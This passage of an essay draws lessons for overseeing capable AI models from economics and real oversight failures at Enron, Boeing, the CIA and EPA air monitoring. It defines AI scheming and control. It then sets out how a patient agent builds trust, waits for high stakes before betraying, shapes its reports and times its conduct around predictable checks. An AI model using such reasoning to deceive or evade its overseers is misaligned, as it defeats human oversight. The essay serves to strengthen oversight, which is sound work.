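# Lessons from human overseers who tried to check a more capable strategic agent

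## Why is it hard to check someone who knows more than you do?

Oversight means checking what someone else does, with at least some power to correct it. Company boards oversee chief executives, regulators oversee banks, auditors check other people's accounts, and arms inspectors visit plants whose owners often don't want them there. In most of these cases, the party under inspection knows the business better than the inspector does and may benefit from keeping the inspector less informed. Economists have studied this as the principal-agent problem for about half a century, and people who study espionage and treaties have approached it differently. AI developers now face a version of it because they have to supervise models that outperform them at a growing share of the work.

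### A part-time board and a full-time chief executive

A company's board might meet eight times a year, and its directors might have other jobs. The chief executive is in the building every day, knows which customers are about to leave, and has staff who write the papers the directors read.

*The Economics of Agency* (Arrow, 1984) gives the standard description of such a relation. One person, the agent, chooses among several actions, and the choice affects both the agent and a second person, the principal. The principal usually sets in advance how the agent's reward will depend on what the principal can observe. Here the shareholders are the principal, the chief executive is the agent, and the board is the overseer, the party that does the checking. An overseer may be the principal, but is often, as here, another agent with its own reasons to check carefully or not.

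In Arrow's account, the relation between principal and agent is difficult because the principal cannot see the agent's action and the result depends partly on luck. If profits depended only on the chief executive's decisions, the board could infer those decisions from the accounts. But a bad year may be caused by a lazy chief executive or by a recession, and the accounts look much the same either way.

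The chief executive in this example has three advantages over the directors. She knows more about the company, she controls most of the evidence that reaches the board, and she is better at running the business and perhaps at arguing for what she wants.

A board can narrow the gap in knowledge by spending time on it, but part-time directors lack the time. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, cite earlier research which found that company directors cannot manage control, monitoring and oversight all at once. Control over the evidence is probably the easiest advantage to reduce, because a board can appoint its own auditor or talk to staff directly. Neither step requires the directors to be cleverer than the person they are checking.

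A gap in skill is harder to overcome than a gap in information. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) treats the two as separate problems. A director could read every document in the building and still not know whether the engineering plan is sound. Superior skill is also the reason for hiring the agent. In Arrow's example, a patient relies on a doctor because the doctor knows more, and for the same reason can't judge whether the doctor is being diligent. An overseer can hire an expert to help, but then has to check the expert too.

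Still, an overseer does not always need the agent's skill. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a driver who judges speed badly but can read a speedometer, and some oversight problems allow a similarly direct measurement. Overseers can also partly protect themselves against a persuasive agent. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes hard information, which the listener can verify without effort or expense, from soft information, which the listener can treat only as a suggestion. A signed contract is hard information, while a chief executive's eloquent forecast about a merger is soft. A board that acts only on hard information will be less swayed by the chief executive's eloquence, but it will also miss some good advice.

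### Hidden action and hidden type

Arrow divides agency problems into two families. In a hidden-action problem, the agent does something the principal cannot observe, and effort is the usual example. In a hidden-information problem, the agent has seen something the principal has not, so the principal may watch the action and still be unable to tell whether it was the right one.

The sort of agent an overseer is dealing with matters more than most other hidden information. Economists call this the agent's type, which may be a level of ability, a degree of honesty, or a set of aims.

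Hidden action has fairly good remedies, at least in theory. The principal can pay for results, inspect occasionally, and punish any misconduct found. For some kinds of hidden type, the principal can offer a menu of options and let agents sort themselves by what they choose. Insurers do this when they offer a lower premium to customers who accept a larger deductible (the part of a loss that customers pay themselves), which appeals to people who expect few losses but not to those who expect many. But the menu works only if different types prefer different options, and an agent that mainly wants to pass as honest will choose whatever an honest agent would.

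Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, modelled a person who must decide whether to trust someone whose motives are uncertain and who can show reliability only through conduct. Reliable conduct builds trust, so the person being judged benefits from being reliable for a while whatever their motives, and in some situations they then benefit from exploiting that trust. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) describe a similar pattern in the later literature, in which people typically build trust early and then exploit it, which destroys the trust. Their own model extends the pattern to capability. A spy with a source of secret intelligence leaves it unused for a time to seem ignorant, and the reassured target acts more openly.

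*Trust and Betrayals* (2020) shows how less reliable agents can gain from an overseer's uncertainty. In its model, a seller promises a buyer high quality. The seller's type determines how much honest effort costs her, and every type would gain by shirking once the buyer trusts her. Although the buyer sees the whole record of past dealings, every type except the one with the lowest cost of effort does better than it would if the buyer knew its type, because it benefits from the reputation of the most reliable type.

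A clean record can be weak evidence of trustworthiness. Suppose a board thinks that one in ten candidates for chief executive would behave perfectly only until a large enough prize appeared. If the person it hires has ten spotless years in which no such prize appears, the board should still see a one-in-ten chance that it hired that kind of person, because either kind would have behaved perfectly. More observation under the same conditions does not help, however careful it is.

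How long would such an agent wait? Axelrod (1979), in *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, asked this about double agents, broken codes and other means of deception that their owner may lose by using. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, turned the idea into a short formula. The chance that the resource survives a period if its owner leaves it alone is its Persistence, $P$. The chance that it survives being used is its Stealth, $S$. The stakes vary from period to period, and the owner acts once they reach a threshold $T$. If $G(T)$ is the average gain on the occasions when the owner acts, and $w$ discounts the future, the resource is worth

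$$V = \frac{\Pr(s \ge T)\,G(T)}{(1 - wP) + \Pr(s \ge T)\,w(P - S)}$$

Suppose the roll of a die sets the stakes, with $w$ at 0.9 and Stealth at half of Persistence. When Persistence is only 10 percent, the best policy is to act at once, however low the stakes. When the resource is certain to last if unused, the best policy is to wait for a four or better. If the first betrayal is sure to be the last (Stealth is zero), as it would be for an executive whom the board would catch and dismiss, the best policy is to wait for a five or a six. If the payoffs double at each step (1, 2, 4, up to 32) instead of rising evenly, the agent should wait for the largest payoff.

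If overseers reliably detect betrayals and then dismiss the agent, they deter small betrayals but give a patient agent reason to wait for a big one. Checks that might expose a disloyal agent *before* it has done anything give it less reason to wait, because they lower Persistence. This reasoning assumes an agent that calculates well and cares how much it stands to gain, and many human wrongdoers do neither.

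Axelrod concluded that leaders may be most overconfident about predicting an opponent just when the stakes become large. This would be expected if their experience came from occasions too minor for the opponent to use a surprise. He also concluded that the drafters of a treaty can sometimes keep the stakes roughly level from stage to stage, as in a staged withdrawal of troops, so that breaking the treaty is never to either side's advantage. A board can do something similar by expanding a new chief executive's powers in small steps, but it cannot do much about a decision that is large by nature, such as the sale of the company.

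An AI model is scheming when it covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend while appearing to comply. Such a model is a hidden type, meaning that overseers cannot directly observe whether they are dealing with one, and it may be patient. AI control refers to safety measures meant to prevent serious harm even if the model is trying to defeat them, so developers can use them without first establishing whether it is scheming. (Manheim and Homewood use "control" more broadly, for operational measures that prevent failures before or during use, and reserve "oversight" for governance and later review.) People have little experience with scheming models, so they look to the much longer record of boards, auditors and inspectors dealing with strategic people, though it is disputed how well agency theory fits AI.

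### Formal and real authority

A board normally has the right to overrule its chief executive. Aghion and Tirole call this right formal authority and distinguish it from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. Their model shows how one party can hold formal authority while another holds real authority, without anyone breaking a rule.

A superior and a subordinate must choose one project from several that look alike at the outset, and some of those projects would be bad for one or both of them. Each can work at finding out what the projects are worth. The superior succeeds with probability $E$ and the subordinate with probability $e$. If the superior learns the answer, she picks her favourite project, worth $B$ to her. If only the subordinate learns it, he proposes his own favourite, which is worth a fraction $\alpha$ of $B$ to her on average. The fraction measures how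 far their interests agree. If neither learns anything, they do nothing. Her expected payoff is therefore

$$EB + (1 - E)\,e\,\alpha B - g_P(E)$$

where $g_P(E)$ is what her own investigation costs her.

The middle term covers the case where the superior rubber-stamps the proposal. She has learned nothing, so she has no better project to put in its place, and picking one blindly could leave her with something much worse. The proposal is worth $\alpha B$ to her on average, which is better than doing nothing, so she rightly approves it. The subordinate now has real authority, although the organisation chart has not changed.

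A shortage of time also makes checking harder. A superior with too many subordinates learns less about each one's projects, and when a decision is urgent, she investigates briefly or not at all. Directors who don't engage with the annual report until it arrives usually have to accept it. Aghion and Tirole add that a subordinate whose project would not suit his superior may want to bring it to her late, though a superior who understands this can treat lateness as a warning.

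It would seem to follow that the superior should simply learn more. But the subordinate's effort depends on what he expects her to do with the knowledge. He gets a private benefit $b$ from his favourite project, and he works at finding it up to the point where

$$(1 - E)\,b = g_A'(e)$$

that is, until the cost of a little more effort equals the benefit multiplied by the chance that she will not be in a position to override him. As $E$ goes up, $e$ comes down. Why spend months on a plan that the board will probably replace with its own?

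An invented example shows that this can matter a good deal. The best project is worth 100 to the board, and the chief executive's favourite is worth 80. She has a 90 percent chance of finding her favourite if the board never investigates, and that chance falls in proportion to the board's own chance of success. A board that never investigates can expect 72. A board that finds the best project 30 percent of the time can expect only about 65, because the chief executive's chance has dropped to 63 percent. The board has to succeed more than about 61 percent of the time to do better than if it never investigated, even before counting the directors' time.

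A superior's promise not to interfere would solve the problem if subordinates believed it, but they don't, because the superior gains by examining a proposal once it has been made. Aghion and Tirole conclude that a firm does best to give its superiors somewhat more work than they can handle, because subordinates can believe that a superior is too busy to interfere.

Checking damages an agent's initiative when the overseer second-guesses the agent's judgement. Aghion and Tirole contrast their model of this with one in which both sides know in advance what counts as wrong, such as embezzling funds or cheating on taxes. In that second model, more checking makes the agent behave better, with no offsetting loss.

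The other limit is that the model assumes the subordinate's favourite project is at worst tolerable. In a variant with hard (verifiable) information, one of the serious candidate projects would do the superior real harm. Her formal authority then helps even when she knows nothing, because she can refuse every proposal until the subordinate produces evidence that rules out the harmful project. This variant seems the better guide for an agent whose aims might be badly opposed to the overseer's.

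### Three ways for a check to backfire

A check backfires when it leaves the overseer worse off than no check at all. The agent can behave worse, or the overseer can end up with worse information or less power.

The right to overrule can worsen a subordinate's conduct, as in the case just described, where he puts in less effort because he expects his superior to override him. It can also worsen the superior's information. In an extension of the same model, the subordinate has private knowledge from the start that would make her investigation easier, but he shares it only if her becoming informed is likely to benefit him. When their interests diverge enough, he keeps it to himself, and he may do so precisely because she can overrule him. An independent agent in the same position would have told her.

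Loss of power is the least obvious of the three. Aghion and Tirole begin from the economist Herbert Simon's definition of authority, under which a boss has authority only within the area where the worker accepts the boss's decisions. An order outside that area may fail, and the failure shows everyone where the boss's authority ends. An overseer who tries to dismiss an agent that staff and investors insist on keeping can end up weaker, as the board of the AI company OpenAI did in November 2023.

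One of the three can improve while another gets worse. A surprise audit might improve conduct but also teach the staff to write less down, and it would look successful in a study that measured only conduct.

### How to read the evidence

Frauds enter the record when somebody uncovers them, so case histories are full of agents who made a mistake or whom a colleague exposed. They leave out agents who never drew suspicion and frauds that nobody attempted because the checks looked too dangerous. The first omission makes overseers look more effective than they are, the second makes them look less effective, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

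Counting how often overseers intervene doesn't show how well they are checking. Aghion and Tirole considered measuring real authority by the number of times a superior overrules her subordinates, but warned that subordinates don't propose projects they know will be rejected. A board that has rejected nothing in five years may be inattentive, or it may be so alert that nobody brings it a bad proposal.

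Field experiments deal with much of the problem, because researchers decide at random who faces a check and can measure conduct separately from the check. But they can randomise inspections of local officials or small firms far more easily than inspections of a large bank's trading desk or a government's weapons programme. Local officials and small firms do respond to checks, and some cheat ingeniously, but they rarely have a staff to plan around the inspector. Good results with them are therefore stronger evidence that checks work against ordinary temptation than that they work against a brilliant opponent.

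Principal-agent theory simply assumes that the agent is a brilliant opponent, and it leaves out much of what keeps real agents in line. Arrow acknowledged that although the relation between patient and doctor fits the model almost perfectly, doctors' fees do not depend on whether the patient recovers. Professional ethics, which doctors learn in training and which reputation and formal penalties reinforce, provide much of the control that the model attributes to pay.

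## What happens when the overseer's information comes from the agent?

Most overseers rely mainly on information from the people they oversee. A regulator, for instance, usually starts with the company's own test results. This takes few resources and often works. But an agent who knows how the overseer will use a report has a reason to shape it, and the overseer can lose much information even if nobody lies.

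### Why an interested expert is vague

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies a simple version of the problem. An expert knows a fact and sends a message about it to a listener, who then makes a decision that affects them both. Economists call the message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send, binds nobody and can't be verified.

Suppose a division of a company needs between nothing and $100 million of new investment, with every amount equally likely. The chief executive knows how much it needs, but the board doesn't. The board wants to approve exactly that amount, while the chief executive always wants $5 million more. Each side's loss grows with the square of the difference between the amount approved and the amount it wanted.

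If the board took exact figures at face value, the chief executive would add 5 to each of them. The board would expect this and subtract 5, so she would add 10, and the figures would soon be meaningless. Rough categories can still give the board useful information. Suppose both sides take "small" to mean a need below 13.3, "medium" to mean 13.3 to 46.7, and "large" to mean anything higher. The board approves the midpoint of whichever category it hears: 6.7, 30 or 73.3. A chief executive whose division needs 10 would like to get 15. She truthfully says "small" because 6.7 is closer to 15 than 30 is. She could only exaggerate by a whole category, which would get her much more than she wants.

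The boundaries sit where she is indifferent between two messages. At 13.3 she wants 18.3, which is 11.7 away from either of the two amounts on offer. Dean (2017), in *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture slides, works through the algebra. If $b$ is the expert's bias, each category has to be wider than the one below it by $4b$. The categories must all fit into the range of 100, so their number $N$ can be no larger than

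$$2N(N-1)\,b < 100$$

allows. The effect of a growing bias is steep:

| Extra amount the chief executive wants | Most categories she can credibly use | Board's typical error |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 7 | $5.7 million |
| $5 million | 3 | $12.6 million |
| $10 million | 2 | $17.6 million |
| $25 million or more | 1 | $28.9 million |

The typical error is the root-mean-square gap between what the board approves and what the division needs. With only one category, the board learns nothing, so it approves 50 every time.

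The board in this example is not misled on average, because it knows how to interpret each message. But it learns less than it could, which hurts the chief executive too. Crawford and Sobel show that, before the chief executive learns the fact, both sides would prefer the finest set of categories possible in equilibrium. The categories also get wider toward the top, so the board learns least from high claims, which the chief executive is most tempted to make.

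A worse outcome, which economists call babbling, is always possible. If the board ignores whatever the chief executive says, she has no reason to say anything meaningful, and the board is then right to ignore her. An overseer who assumes that every report is worthless may therefore cause the agent to send worthless reports.

A natural fix is to give the overseer its own information. This helps directly, but *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information* (Moreno de Barreda, 2010) shows that it can also make the expert's report less informative, so the overseer may gain less than it expected. The example also assumes that the board knows how large the chief executive's bias is. A board that is unsure what she wants doesn't know where her categories begin and end.

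### Why a tougher board may know less

As in Aghion and Tirole's model, a chief executive may also keep quiet because the board can overrule her. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2005) models this motive. The board both advises the chief executive and monitors her, and it needs the same information for both. If she shares that information, she gets better advice, but the board also becomes more likely to take the decision away from her. She wants to keep the decision because she prefers a different project from the one shareholders prefer and values being in charge.

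In slightly simplified notation, she tells the board what she knows if

$$A \ge p\,(c - s)$$

Here $A$ is what she gains from better advice, $p$ is the rise in the chance that the board takes over once it has the facts, and $c$ is the value she puts on control. The last term, $s$, is a small benefit that partly offsets her loss of control if an informed board takes over, because the board avoids the errors that remain when she decides with its advice.

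The important variable is $p$, because it grows with the board's independence. Suppose better advice is worth 7 to the chief executive, and losing control is a loss of 40 to her after the consolation. She will then share information as long as doing so raises the chance that the board takes control by less than 17.5 percentage points. She would tell everything to a board of old colleagues, for whom the rise is 10 points, but nothing to a tougher board, for whom it is 25 points, even though the tougher board would have made more use of the facts.

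Adams and Ferreira conclude that shareholders sometimes do best with a board just friendly enough that the chief executive will share information with it. If the board has almost no other source of information, shareholders always do at least as well with this kind of board as with one she won't share information with.

Adams and Ferreira argue that a board would struggle to punish a chief executive for silence. Part-time directors may not know what information they need, so they can't easily tell whether she is withholding something or has nothing to report. A more promising remedy is to separate the jobs of advising and monitoring, as some European countries do by having a supervisory board alongside a management board. The chief executive can then ask for advice without giving evidence to her monitors, though presumably only if the advisers don't pass it on.

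I would not extend the case for friendliness to every agent, because in the model the chief executive shares information only if she gains something from doing so. If she is stealing, or is so much better at the job that the directors' advice is useless to her, then $A$ is close to zero and she will tell even a mild monitor nothing. Shareholders who choose a friendly board for such a person give up some checking and get no information in return.

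### When outside directors help

This is hard to test on real companies because they choose their own boards, and a company in trouble may add outsiders to reassure investors. Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010), in *When are outside directors effective?*, avoided much of this problem by using the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which required the audit committees of listed US companies to consist entirely of independent directors. Some companies already met the rule, while others had to change their boards whether or not it suited them.

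The published study reports that adding outsiders to the board improved performance where information about the company was easy to get, and worsened it where information was hard to get. The researchers estimated this difficulty using stock analysts. They treated information as hard to get if few analysts followed the company, if the analysts' earnings forecasts were far off, or if the forecasts disagreed. A 2007 draft by Duchin and colleagues reports that 36 percent of the companies did not meet the coming rule in 2000, and that these companies later raised the outsiders' share of the board by about 11 percentage points. The final figures may differ.

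On a typical board of ten, raising the share of outsiders by ten percentage points means having one more outsider. Where information was easy for outsiders to get, that change increased the return on assets by 2.9 percentage points between 2000 and 2005, and increased Tobin's Q (roughly, a company's market value relative to the book value of its assets) by 19 percent. Where information was hard to get, the return on assets fell by 3.9 points and Tobin's Q by 31 percent. The draft found no clear effect across all companies combined, which may explain why earlier researchers so often found none.

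These effects are very large for one director, and their direction is more believable than their size. The method assumes that companies that failed the rule in 2000 would otherwise have fared like the rest, but the same law changed much else about how companies reported. The researchers also didn't observe what chief executives told their boards. The results fit the friendly-boards model, but they fit equally well with the simpler explanation that outsiders at complicated companies don't know enough.

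Other studies point to both explanations. Faleye, Hoitash and Hoitash (2009), in *Killing the Goose that Lays the Golden Egg?*, looked at boards where most independent directors sat on at least two of the three main committees. These boards monitored better, with less excess pay and less earnings manipulation, but gave weaker strategic advice. A chief executive can't withhold knowledge that directors already have, and Wang, Xie and Zhu (2015), in *Industry Expertise of Independent Directors and Board Monitoring*, found less earnings manipulation where independent directors with industry experience sat on the audit committee.

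### Enron: the board let management run the controls

The energy company Enron was the seventh-largest listed company in the United States when it went bankrupt in December 2001. Its directors had plenty of accounting knowledge, and its audit committee included a former accounting professor and a chartered accountant. *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), a report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, described a harmonious board that normally met five times a year, had routine contact with fewer than a dozen senior officers, and did not regularly meet without management.

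Enron's code of conduct barred employees from profiting personally from firms that did business with Enron. In 1999 and 2000 the board waived this rule three times so that the chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, could run private funds, known as LJM, that would trade with the company. Fastow would in effect be on both sides of these deals. The directors received the first proposal by fax three days before a one-hour telephone meeting, which also covered a stock split, a new corporate jet and a Middle Eastern power plant. Management told them that the first fund could protect Enron against a fall in a volatile stock at no cost.

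The directors asked for few controls at first. The first proposal specified none, and the second specified one, the chief accounting officer's approval of every deal. The third included approval by three senior officers and periodic reviews by board committees. But the board left management to design and run the day-to-day controls, so Fastow's colleagues were checking him, and the directors relied mostly on management to tell them how well the controls were working.

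Enron's directors could have checked much of this without management's help. The second fund's marketing document for investors advertised its managers' inside access to Enron and named two more Enron finance officers who had no waiver. No director recalled asking for the document. One received a copy in the post, as a potential investor, and threw it away unread. In October 2000 the funds reported to their investors on the profits they were making from Enron, and no director asked for that report.

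The directors replied that they had reasonably relied on management, the law firm Vinson & Elkins and the auditor, Arthur Andersen, and that nobody could blame them for problems others had concealed. This is partly fair, because Andersen's partners were more worried than they let on. One wrote in an internal email that the fund was a terrible idea, and David Duncan, who led the Enron audit, agreed. Duncan's safeguard was to make Andersen's acceptance conditional on approval from the board, which was itself relying on Andersen.

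Still, Andersen had rated several of Enron's accounting practices as high risk in a paper it gave the audit committee in February 1999. A lawyer for one of the Andersen partners present said the partners had described some of the practices as pushing the limits. The committee's chairman did not recall this and said Andersen had usually expressed comfort. Nobody disputes that the directors did not ask for a second opinion. Some directors also cited an outside firm's opinion that the first deal was fair, but that opinion arrived about two months after they had approved the deal.

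Fastow argued in his defence that he did not control the funds, because their investors could remove him at will. Andersen noted that removing him would take large majorities in two separate votes, but accepted the arrangement.

The subcommittee's main finding was that the board knew about and approved much of what went wrong. The subcommittee wrote after the collapse, when warning signs are easy to pick out, but this finding does not depend on hindsight. Management told this friendly board quite a lot, as the friendly-boards model would predict, but the directors did very little to verify it.

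### Boeing: the regulator delegated the checking

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify every new airliner, and the law allows it to delegate much of the work to the manufacturer's employees. Boeing engineers did a large part of this work for the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

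The FAA asked Boeing to assess how the aircraft's systems might fail and to propose what pilots needed to learn. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had presented MCAS as a modification of an existing system that would operate only in limited conditions. Boeing later made MCAS more powerful and extended it to low speeds, but sent the FAA no certification documents detailing the change.

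The majority staff of the House transportation committee, also reporting in 2020, found a motive in Boeing's records, where employees had noted in 2013 that calling MCAS a new function might mean more certification work and more pilot training. This resembles the cheap-talk example, with two categories and an agent who prefers the smaller one, except that here the regulator did not adjust for the bias. The staff also found that Boeing did not tell the FAA about a 2012 simulation in which one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS failure and judged the result catastrophic.

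The FAA could have kept the assessment of MCAS with its own engineers and had its own pilots fly the failure in a simulator. It could also have asked its flight-test personnel. The inspector general found that they knew about the more powerful version, while key certification engineers and the officials who decided on pilot training said they did not.

Boeing acknowledged mistakes in its response to the House committee and pointed to changes it had made to its organisation and the aircraft. It had earlier defended the certification as consistent with the FAA's rules. In a January 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA officials responsible for training requirements. Only one of the pilots stood trial, and a jury acquitted him.

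### The CIA: the agency kept the files

In 2009 the Senate intelligence committee began to investigate the CIA's detention and interrogation of terrorism suspects, and asked for the agency's records. The CIA supplied more than six million pages, but the committee's staff could read them only in a building the CIA leased, on a section set aside for them of a computer network the CIA ran.

In 2010 the staff noticed they could no longer open some documents they had already seen. The committee's chair, Senator Dianne Feinstein, told the Senate in March 2014 that the CIA had removed more than 900 documents or pages. By her account, agency personnel first denied this, then blamed contractors, and then said the White House had ordered it, which the White House denied.

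The network also left the committee's work open to searches by the agency. The committee's staff had found drafts of an internal CIA review that, according to Feinstein, supported some of the committee's criticisms. CIA employees searched the committee's section of the network to find out how the staff had got the drafts. In July 2014 the CIA's inspector general found that five employees had improperly gained or arranged access to that section, and that three of them had lacked candour when questioned. The agency had also reported the committee's staff to the Justice Department for possible crimes, based on information that the inspector general found to be inaccurate.

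The committee could have insisted on keeping copies in the Senate's secure offices, or at least made its own index of every file it received. Its staff did take part of the internal review to the Senate, so they still had that part when the dispute broke out.

The CIA maintained that the review was an internal draft the committee had no right to see. Its director, John Brennan, at first dismissed the spying allegations, then apologised to the committee's leaders after the inspector general's findings. A review board appointed by Brennan later recommended no discipline for the five employees, partly because the two sides had never clearly agreed who could enter the committee's section.

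### When reliance becomes dependence

None of these overseers could have done the work without the agent's reports. Relying on those reports is useful when the overseer has a fair chance of discovering a false or incomplete one by some means the agent doesn't control. Enron's board could have checked the funds' documents for investors but didn't. The Senate committee found out about the missing files only because its staff had happened to read them earlier.

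It also matters whether the overseer insists on information that can be verified. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* notes that in models where information is verifiable, agents can withhold it but not lie about it. If good news would be easy to prove, an agent who offers no proof probably has bad news. An overseer can therefore learn a lot by asking for the test record instead of a summary of it, and by treating a refusal as a warning.

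This works only if the overseer knows that the record exists. An Enron director could have asked for the funds' marketing document by name, but an FAA engineer who had never heard of the more powerful version of MCAS had no reason to ask for a revised assessment. Manheim and Homewood argue that meaningful oversight requires understanding a system's parts and how it responds to change. That understanding lets an overseer leave most of the work to the agent and still notice when a report leaves something out, so the agent doesn't control what the overseer asks about.

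## Do checks work better when the agent cannot predict them?

Overseers who doubt the agent's reports can check in person. They usually can't do this all the time, so they have to decide when to visit and whether to give notice. Notice makes a visit go more smoothly, because the right people are there and the files are ready. But it also lets a dishonest agent behave well only when it expects a visit.

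### The arithmetic of random checks

Suppose a factory can dump waste in a river on any day. It gains 10 from a day of dumping if nobody catches it and loses 40 if an inspector does. Assume for now that an inspector who visits on a day of dumping always notices. Economists call this an inspection game.

If the inspector visits on one day in four, chosen at random, dumping gives the factory a 75 percent chance of gaining 10 and a 25 percent chance of losing 40. The expected gain is 7.5 and the expected loss is 10, so the factory complies every day. If the inspector makes the same number of visits but publishes the dates in advance, the factory complies on those dates and dumps on the other three days in four at no risk.

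The factory is indifferent when the chance of a visit, $p$, satisfies

$$(1 - p) \times 10 = p \times 40$$

which gives $p = 10/50$, or one in five. In general, the break-even probability is the gain from an undetected violation divided by the sum of that gain and the loss from a detected one. Random visits at a higher rate deter this factory completely, and random visits at a lower rate don't deter it at all.

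An overseer with too few inspectors can therefore do better by being partly predictable. With visits on one day in eight, the factory expects to gain 8.75 from dumping and lose 5, so it dumps every day. If the inspector instead announces that visits will fall only on every second day, and picks a quarter of those days at random, the factory will comply half the time without any extra visits.

The break-even rate rises if the factory can fool the inspector. If the inspector misses the dumping on half the visits, an inspector who comes one day in four will catch it only one time in eight, and dumping pays again. To deter it, the inspector would have to come on more than two days in five.

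The inspector also has to keep coming when there is nothing to find. Suppose a visit costs the inspector 1, and catching a violation is worth 20 to it. A visit is worthwhile only if the chance of finding dumping is above one in twenty. An inspector who decides afresh each morning will stay at home while the factory is complying, and the factory will notice. The only stable outcome is for the factory to dump at random on one day in twenty and the inspector to visit at random on one day in five. A heavier fine would then reduce visits but not dumping. An overseer can avoid this by committing to a rate of checks, which it can publish, while keeping the dates secret.

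### Air monitors that ran one day in six

For more than twenty years, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced in advance the days on which many air pollution monitors would run. Federal law limits the amount of fine particles in outdoor air, and areas over the limit face stricter permits and can lose highway money. Many monitors collect the particles on a filter that a technician has to fetch by hand. To save money, the EPA let many sites run only one day in six, and each year it posted the next year's calendar on its website.

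*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite images to measure air pollution when the monitors were off. The images covered 1,193 sites where monitors ran one day in six between 2001 and 2013. Pollution was about level across the five unmonitored days and 1.6 percent lower on the monitored day.

Neither the weather nor the working week follows a six-day cycle, so the gap is hard to explain without the monitoring calendar. Zou also looked for the gap where nobody had a reason to create one, and found none around monitors that ran every day or around monitors that followed a similar calendar but measured other pollutants with no legal limit. When the EPA's partners retired a monitor, the gap at that site closed, although the calendar still marked the days it would have run.

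The average gap of 1.6 percent is small, roughly the difference between weekdays and weekends. But the gap was above 7 percent when the county's readings in the previous month had exceeded the annual limit, and close to zero when the air had recently been clean. The inspection game predicts this pattern, since an area in no danger of a penalty gains nothing by timing its pollution.

The penalty falls on a whole area, so one factory acting alone would have little reason to cut pollution on monitored days. Zou suspected that local governments helped to coordinate. Many of them issue public warnings when they expect bad air, asking people to drive less and save energy, and they were about 10 percent more likely to issue one on a monitored day. That difference amounts to only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings in the data, so it suggests that local governments were involved but does little to explain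 the gap. Large gaps were also more common where many people worked in wood-product manufacturing, which has spare capacity and can shift production between days. Power plants often run around the clock and can't shift production as cheaply.

In September 2025, the EPA's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, returned to the question in *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring*. The report covered 2014 to 2020 and used pollution estimates that combined satellite data, weather and ground readings. Pollution was about 9 percent higher on days without monitoring at sites that monitored one day in three, and about 4 percent higher at daily sites when their monitors were off. The result for one-day-in-six sites was inconclusive. Zou had found almost the reverse, with no significant gap at one-day-in-three sites overall.

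Zou's study is the stronger of the two. The inspector general's averages accounted only for whether the monitor was on, and they included days of wildfire smoke. The pollution estimates also drew partly on monitor readings, which could create a difference between days with a reading and days without one. The site-by-site results are better evidence than the averages. Among 423 sites that ran intermittently, 151 had significantly dirtier air on days when the monitor was off, and only 17 had significantly cleaner air. Among 609 daily sites, the split was 22 to 24, which chance or weather might produce.

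The inspector general cautioned that the analysis did not show malicious behaviour at any specific site. The EPA replied that its own analyses did not support the findings, but it didn't share those analyses. If the gaps are real, 31 of the 173 sites with dirtier air on days without monitoring would go from meeting the legal annual limit to exceeding it.

The inspector general recommended restricting the calendar to state, local and tribal agencies and their laboratories, and the EPA stopped posting it in December 2024. This should keep factory managers from looking up the dates. But local governments still receive the calendar, including those whose warnings Zou found clustered on monitored days. And because the cycle is regular, anyone who sees a technician change a filter can count forward to the next date.

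A random calendar would be harder to predict, but technicians would still need to know it in advance. Zou therefore favoured more frequent monitoring and automatic monitors that run continuously. States have been moving to continuous monitors anyway; the share of sites that run intermittently fell from 58 percent in 2014 to 20 percent in 2023. The inspector general's other recommendation was to screen all sites regularly against satellite and similar data, which would reveal suspicious patterns regardless of who caused them.

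Continuous monitoring doesn't help if the agent can watch the results as they come in. The inspector general describes a company in Texas that received air readings from the state every five minutes. According to a news organisation, the company used them to adjust its emissions whenever a nearby monitor began to register too much pollution. Oklahoma had given a plant owned by the same company similar access, but withdrew it after receiving a similar allegation.

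### Fish sellers in Chile

Satellite data can show that people respond to a calendar, but not how they learn to get around a check. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) studied this learning in *Slippery Fish*, using an experiment on illegal fish sales in Chile. Each September the Chilean government bans the sale of Pacific hake, a cheap and badly overfished species, so that it can reproduce. Most people buy hake at outdoor markets, from vendors who move between neighbourhoods in a fixed weekly pattern. The researchers call a group of vendors who travel together a circuit.

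For the 2015 ban, the researchers randomly assigned 83 of 106 circuits to receive visits from government inspectors and left the other 23 as a comparison. They assigned some of the 83 to visits on a fixed schedule, such as the same weekday and hour every week, and others to visits on varying days. Separately, they assigned some to one visit a week and others to several. A vendor caught selling hake lost the fish and paid a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings. The inspectors did not know they were part of an experiment.

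To measure sales, the researchers hired 29 mystery shoppers, mostly women in their forties, who looked like the markets' usual customers. The shoppers made about 900 visits during the ban and asked for hake even when none was on display. They did not know which circuits the inspectors were visiting, and their reports gave the researchers a measure of sales that was independent of the inspectors' findings. Inspectors recorded illegal hake at 11 percent of the stalls they checked, about a third of the rate the shoppers saw.

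The inspections cut the share of stalls openly selling fresh hake by 17.8 percentage points relative to the comparison circuits. But some vendors had moved the fish to a cooler behind the price board. Others put it on ice and said they had caught it in August, before the ban. Inspectors tended to let this pass, even though the ban covered frozen fish too. Many of these vendors told the shoppers that the "frozen" fish was fresh, and stalls without a freezer were, if anything, more likely to offer it. When the researchers also counted hidden and "frozen" hake, the fall shrank to 13.0 points and was no longer statistically significant.

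By the end of the month, nearly 70 percent of the stalls still selling hake in the inspected circuits were hiding or "freezing" it. No vendor did either in comparison markets far from any inspections. A regulator that counted only the hake on display would have overestimated its success.

The effect of inspections on all hake sales, including hidden and "frozen" fish, depended heavily on the schedule:

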